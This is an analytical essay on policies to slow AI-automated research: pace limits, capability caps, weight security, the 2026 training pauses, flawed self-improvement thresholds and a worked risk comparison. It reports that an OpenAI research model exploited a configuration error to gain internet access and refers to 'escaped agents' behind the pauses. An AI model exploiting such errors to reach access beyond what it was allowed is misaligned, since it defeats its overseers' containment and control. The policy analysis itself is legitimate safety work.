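Mowshowitz welcomes the agreements but thinks they fall short of the employee-like access that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, promised in September. Apollo will have six people at OpenAI for four months. They may learn a lot about the models they examine, but four months is a short time to supervise a company.

### Limits on pace

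Limits on pace are aimed at the acceleration itself. Amodei wants AI development to slow down, but he considers stopping or pausing it neither feasible nor desirable, partly because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first. He proposes making companies wait before they use a much more capable model to develop the next one. Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026) reports that the wait would be about 60 to 90 days and that a regulator could extend it. Anthropic is trying a 14-day wait itself, during which it may still use the new model for safety and security work.

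A fixed wait between generations of models slows research by a larger percentage as development gets faster. Suppose a company takes 90 days to develop each generation and must then wait before starting the next. A 14-day wait reduces its pace by 13%, and a 90-day wait halves it. If AI shortens development to 14 days, the 14-day wait halves the pace and the 90-day wait cuts it by 87%. With a 90-day wait, the company could complete at most about four generations a year, however quickly its AI researchers worked.

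The real effect would be smaller, because staff and older models could continue their research during the wait. The rule also doesn't limit how much each generation may improve on the last. Someone also has to decide which work counts as safety research. The Tech Trenches blog post *Same Song, New Ticker* points out that at Anthropic, the company decides.

OpenAI's proposed limits on how far AI may exceed human intelligence would restrict how capable AI systems become instead of how often they improve. Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, published the proposal on 30 November, the same day as Amodei's. *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the two want AI companies to agree on these limits and to have safeguards in place before each increase in capability.

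OpenAI favours defining the steps by perplexity, a measure of how well a language model predicts text, but would use other tests too, according to NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026). Cyber risk in particular would require other tests, because two models that predict text equally well could differ greatly at hacking if one had extra training in it.

Slower research doesn't help every defence. In the exposure-window model, slowing research from four times today's pace to twice today's pace helps the slow-to-build and fully digital defences. But the research-heavy defence then arrives a year and a half late instead of one year late, because AI does its share of the work more slowly.

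A limit can exempt some defensive work. When OpenAI tightened its security in August, it moved safety and alignment research (work on making AI systems behave as intended) to the new secure systems first, so it could resume before the rest. But even with an exemption, vaccine designers would still have to wait for the better general model that the limit delayed.

The effect on power concentration depends on which companies the limit applies to. Chan and colleagues warn that a badly designed rule could let a government slow research at every company except a favoured one. Suppose two companies are level, and a regulator stops one of them for 90 days while the other works at ten times today's pace. The favoured company ends up ahead by 30 months of progress at today's pace. A limit on both would keep them level, though it would also help any foreign company it didn't cover.

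Amodei would respond to foreign competition by combining slower American development with continued American controls on exports to China and cooperation with China on safety. This would preserve an American lead while the rules take effect. Someone who fears American dominance as much as Chinese dominance would see less benefit in it.

### Security that also hides

Better protection of model weights would keep thieves from obtaining a hacking tool and a large supply of AI researchers. Anthropic now requires restricted computing clusters for its most sensitive models and has dealt with more than 18,000 internal vulnerabilities, according to UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026).

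Keeping a model's weights secret reduces biological and cyber risks only for the few months until open models catch up. It can also concentrate power further, because it gives executives a legitimate reason to restrict the model to a few trusted researchers and slows down rivals who might have copied it. Auditors working inside the secure network would help, because they could see how the model is used while its weights stay secret.

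Similarly, a company that delays a model's release can give up sales to protect the public while its private advantage in research grows. Tech Trenches reports that Amodei said Anthropic had held Mythos back from February to June and had probably given up much of a several-month lead by doing so. The delay made attackers wait for the model, but Anthropic's own staff were using Mythos Preview in early 2026 and reported large gains in productivity.

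### The pauses of 2026

Until 2026, it was unclear whether a leading AI company would slow down for safety. Anthropic had promised to pause training if its models became too capable for its safeguards, but it weakened the promise in February, according to Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026). Semafor reported at the time that the new policy no longer required a pause if Anthropic lacked a significant lead over its competitors.

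After the break-in at Hugging Face in July, OpenAI stopped running its most advanced models in research clusters on tasks where they could execute code or reach the internet. In August, it found early evidence that Astra might be at the Critical level for cybersecurity. It paused reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from its own attempts, for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. It also put its largest planned reinforcement learning run on hold.

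OpenAI's two-week pause in AI training was the first time it had paused any development for safety reasons, according to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026). Its framework had committed it to pausing development once a model reached the Critical level. OpenAI later judged Astra's safeguards good enough and released the model in September.

A longer pause soon followed. In September, one of OpenAI's research models used a configuration error to gain limited internet access, and the company paused training of its most capable models, The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports. Training resumed on 23 October with internet access barred, according to KSL's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training with enhanced security, no internet access*. OpenAI says the pause had a "real competitive cost".

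In August, Anthropic had said that its safeguards prevented the kind of behaviour that might require a pause like OpenAI's, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026). But on 30 November, Amodei announced that Anthropic had postponed the first stage of training for its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. He said no incident had caused the delay. The company wanted to protect the weights better and improve the model's alignment, and would wait longer if it wasn't satisfied by January. Smaller research projects continued.

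So companies can stop valuable work for weeks, even in a close race. But no company appears to have paused because its research had become too fast. Escaped agents and hacking ability prompted OpenAI's pauses, although the company also said rapid progress in its internal research had made the work more urgent. A threshold for cyberattacks therefore slowed research in general, which suggests that upstream and downstream measures can overlap.

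The pauses were also short compared with the time many defences need. At four times today's pace, the slow-to-build defence leaves a two-year gap. Six weeks would close about 6% of that gap, and only if builders used the time.

Outsiders can't check the length of Anthropic's delay because, as Tech Trenches points out, nobody outside the company saw the original date or will see the training begin. Outsiders have some reason to believe the announcement, since Anthropic had already told investors in October that it was delaying the training by more than a month, and false statements in a prospectus carry legal risks. But a rival deciding whether to slow down too would want better evidence.

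OpenAI has the same problem and says it makes major safety decisions without knowing whether its rivals follow comparable standards. A company that pauses bears the whole burden of doing so, while everyone shares the benefit. Even if four companies all prefer a common pause to none, each may keep going because it expects the others to.

### A threshold that may trigger too late

A company that commits to stopping development at a threshold has to choose the threshold well. The online post *OpenAI’s red line for AI self-improvement is fundamentally flawed* criticises OpenAI's most serious self-improvement threshold, at which the company would halt development until it had adequate safeguards. One way to reach this threshold is for AI progress to speed up fivefold for several months.

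If "several" means six months, a company would make 30 months' worth of progress at the 2024 pace before triggering OpenAI's threshold. The post rounds this to three years and warns that the pace might well rise beyond fivefold during those months. A company that doubled its pace and kept it there forever would meet Anthropic's threshold but never reach OpenAI's by this route. The post says the other route, a superhuman research agent, would also trigger OpenAI's threshold far too late.

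The post also objects that OpenAI doesn't define a "generation" or "several months". Estimates of how long algorithms take to become twice as efficient range from 4.5 to 14.3 months, so a large acceleration might be hard to tell from measurement error. The post's other objection is that OpenAI makes this judgment alone. In OpenAI's report on GPT-5.5, self-improvement was the only tracked danger for which it listed no outside evaluator.

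Under this proposal, companies would stop once AI succeeds half the time at tasks that take a person two months, as measured by an independent body. This threshold would be clearer but is hard to measure at present, because two months of full-time work is more than 20 times as long as the 16-hour tasks at the top of METR's current test.

A late threshold for self-improvement matters most for concentration of power, because OpenAI's framework has separate thresholds for biological and cyber capabilities but none for power. If the self-improvement threshold triggers too late, by 30 months' worth of progress, nothing else in the framework is likely to stop the company's leaders from gaining a large private lead.

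The framework also lets OpenAI weaken its safeguards if a rival releases a comparable system without comparable protection. OpenAI would have to say so publicly, remain more protective than the rival, and judge that the change doesn't meaningfully increase the overall risk. *The 2025 OpenAI Preparedness Framework does not guarantee any AI risk mitigation* (2025), an academic analysis of what the framework requires of OpenAI's leadership, board and safety advisers, reaches the broader conclusion in its title. Yet OpenAI did pause in August, before it was sure that Astra had reached the Critical level, so a framework without guarantees can still influence a company that wants to keep its word.

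### From promises to law

The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which President Trump and six technology companies signed in September, goes a little beyond separate promises. According to the Associated Press, it covers internal controls, an external auditor and a committee of each company's board. It is voluntary, so a company could legally ignore it. It has had some effect, because OpenAI says its agreements with the four evaluators support its commitments under the accord. But it doesn't bind developers that didn't sign it, including many that publish open models.

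Even binding rules require little reporting on how companies use AI internally for research. Chan and colleagues find this gap in rules that include California's and New York's laws on advanced AI and the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose models. A company could therefore comply with all of them while telling the authorities little about how much of its research is done by AI.

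Amodei's proposals would close much of this gap. Companies would have to assess the risks of a new advanced model when they start training it, when they begin using it internally, and before they release it. The authorities could block training or internal use as well as sales. Federal law would set a minimum, and states could generally go further. In September, OpenAI also said in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* that companies should have to document the safety of their most advanced reinforcement learning runs before continuing them.

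A power to block internal use would help against all three risks if an honest regulator held it, but a dishonest government could use it to stop any company it disliked. Clear legal criteria, the same tests for every company and a right of appeal would make this abuse harder, but they would also slow the regulator down. If progress were ten times as fast as it is today, as much would happen during a three-month appeal as now happens in 30 months.

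Some critics doubt that companies racing to build advanced AI can also lead the effort to slow it down. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz accepts Amodei's view that a leading company can pull others towards better safety practices, but replies that Anthropic also pulls them into a faster race. He considers even Anthropic's own safety practices badly inadequate. A law that applied to every company would be less open to this criticism than another promise by Anthropic.

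### Comparing the two kinds of effort

Even if upstream measures work and have no side effects, they may achieve less than a measure against a single risk. An example with made-up numbers shows why.

Let each of the three risks amount to one unit of expected harm without an intelligence explosion. Automated research has a 30% chance of causing one, which would triple the biological risk, raise the cyber risk by a fifth and quadruple the risk from concentrated power. In the terms of the attributable-share formula, *q* is 0.3 and *m* is 3, 1.2 and 4. The added risk is *q(m − 1)* for each:

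- biology: 0.3 × 2 = 0.6 units
- cyber: 0.3 × 0.2 = 0.06 units
- power: 0.3 × 3 = 0.9 units

Together these added risks come to 1.56 units, so an upstream measure that removes a tenth of them reduces risk by 0.156 units. The whole biological risk, with and without an explosion, is 1.6 units, so a downstream measure that cuts it by a tenth reduces risk by 0.16 units. The downstream measure does slightly better, even though the upstream measure reduces all three risks.

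| Chance of an explosion | Units saved by removing 10% of the added risk | Units saved by cutting biological risk by 10% |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.052 | 0.12 |
| 30% | 0.156 | 0.16 |
| 60% | 0.312 | 0.22 |

At a 10% chance, the upstream measure would have to be about 2.3 times as effective to match the biological one. The two are equal at a chance of about 31%.

Most of the upstream benefit in this example comes from reducing the risk of concentrated power, which accounts for 58% of the added risk. Cyber accounts for only 4%. If secrecy or favouritism cancelled the benefit for power, the upstream measure would save 0.066 units, less than half as much as the biological measure, so side effects on one risk can determine which measure is better.

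The biological measure may also reduce risk by less than calculated. The calculation assumes that it works as well against the new weapons an explosion might bring as against today's dangers, but a stockpile of drugs for known diseases might reduce only the original unit of risk. It would then save 0.1 units, and the upstream measure would be better if the chance of an explosion were 30%, but not if it were 10%.

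These results don't account for what each measure costs. If the money that cuts biological risk by 10% could instead remove 20% of the added risk from automated research, the upstream measure would save 0.312 units at a 30% chance and be the better use of the money. If the same money could remove only 2% of the added risk, the upstream measure would save 0.031 units, regardless of how many risks it affected.

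### How experts rank the risks

The example starts all three risks at the same size. The panel of 272 AI experts mentioned earlier offers some support for that, though it answered a slightly different question. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) asked the panel to judge 24 risks over the five years to late 2030. They used the Delphi method, in which experts answer anonymously, read one another's reasons and may then change their answers. 214 people completed all three rounds, which ran between September and November 2025.

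For each risk they knew about, the experts divided 100 percentage points among five levels of harm, from negligible to catastrophic. They did this once for a future with no new measures against AI risks and once for a future with "pragmatic" and cost-effective measures. The table shows the results for the four risks that matter most here.

| Risk | Average severity (1 to 5), no new measures | Chance of catastrophe, no new measures | Chance of catastrophe, pragmatic measures |
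|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capabilities | 3.49 | 21.5% | 12% |
| Competitive dynamics | 3.49 | 16.6% | 7% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 3.49 | 21.0% | 12% |
| Power centralization | 3.47 | 18.0% | 11% |

The experts considered weapons, cyberattacks and centralized power about equally severe. Their estimates of the chance of catastrophe are too close to rank, since the 95% intervals overlap, at about 15% to 27% for weapons and 12% to 25% for power. The study also put biological weapons and cyberattacks in one category, so it can't show which the experts feared more.

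Saeri and colleagues didn't list automated research as a separate category. They included AI development in "dangerous capabilities", along with deception, weapons design and several other abilities. The high rating for that category therefore doesn't show how worried the experts were about automated research itself, or how much they thought it would add to the other risks.

The experts' estimates for competitive dynamics, meaning a race in which developers release unsafe systems, fell proportionally more than those for the other three risks. This might mean that the experts thought agreements to slow the race would work. But each expert could imagine different measures, and Saeri and colleagues say that their design can't separate confidence in the measures from other explanations. They didn't ask the experts which measures would work or what they would cost.

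The percentages themselves may also be unreliable. The participants were specialists in AI risk rather than people with a record of accurate forecasts, and those who volunteered may be more worried than their colleagues. The survey also predates the incidents and pauses of 2026.

Saeri and colleagues give a reason to expect broad benefits from action by AI companies. One model can help with cyberattacks, weapons and false information, so better safeguards in that model can reduce several risks at once. But these safeguards don't require anyone to slow automated research. They also treat the concentration of power as partly a matter of markets and politics, which competition policy and labour protections can address better than changes to a model.

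### The dispute over priorities

People who put automated research first can argue that it has a deadline. Chan and colleagues warn that it may be too late to act once an explosion begins. Governments may no longer be able to slow the research by then, whereas they can still improve their hospitals or computer systems, even if starting earlier would have been better. Upstream measures could also help with dangers that nobody has thought of yet, which a programme that screens DNA orders can't do.

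Salib (2026), in *AI Will Not Want to Self-Improve*, warns that concern about self-improving AI could become a "myopic focus" on insignificant paths to danger, leading people to overlook the most significant ones. It could also hold back innovation that might make AI safer. His main argument is about whether an AI system would choose to improve itself, so it doesn't directly apply to companies that automate research to make better products. His warning about attention could still apply to them.

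The example above partly supports this worry. With a 30% chance of an explosion, the total risk is 4.56 units, and about two-thirds of it (3 units) would exist anyway. A parliament that spent all its time on automated research would not reduce that part. For example, it would not help hospitals with old software, which are at risk whether or not AI research speeds up.

Whether the two kinds of work compete is less clear. Few of the officials who write rules for AI companies would otherwise be developing vaccines. A slowdown can even free people to work on defence. Anthropic has moved dozens of technical staff to safety and related work in recent months, mainly from teams that made its models more capable, and is moving more than 100 others. The two kinds of work are more likely to compete for legislators' time and philanthropists' money.

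Chan and colleagues want governments to consider limits on automated research, funding for medical countermeasures against AI-enabled biological threats, and support for useful research through prizes, tax incentives and advance promises to buy the results. They don't say how much money or effort each should get, so a government with a fixed budget would still have to decide how to divide it.

Reporting on research automation would make that choice easier. In the example, the biological measure saves more than twice as much as the upstream one if the chance of an explosion is 10%, but the upstream one saves about 40% more if the chance is 60%. Better figures on how fast algorithms improve, and how much AI contributes to that improvement, could narrow that range. Collecting them would probably cost far less than slowing research or rebuilding a country's ventilation.
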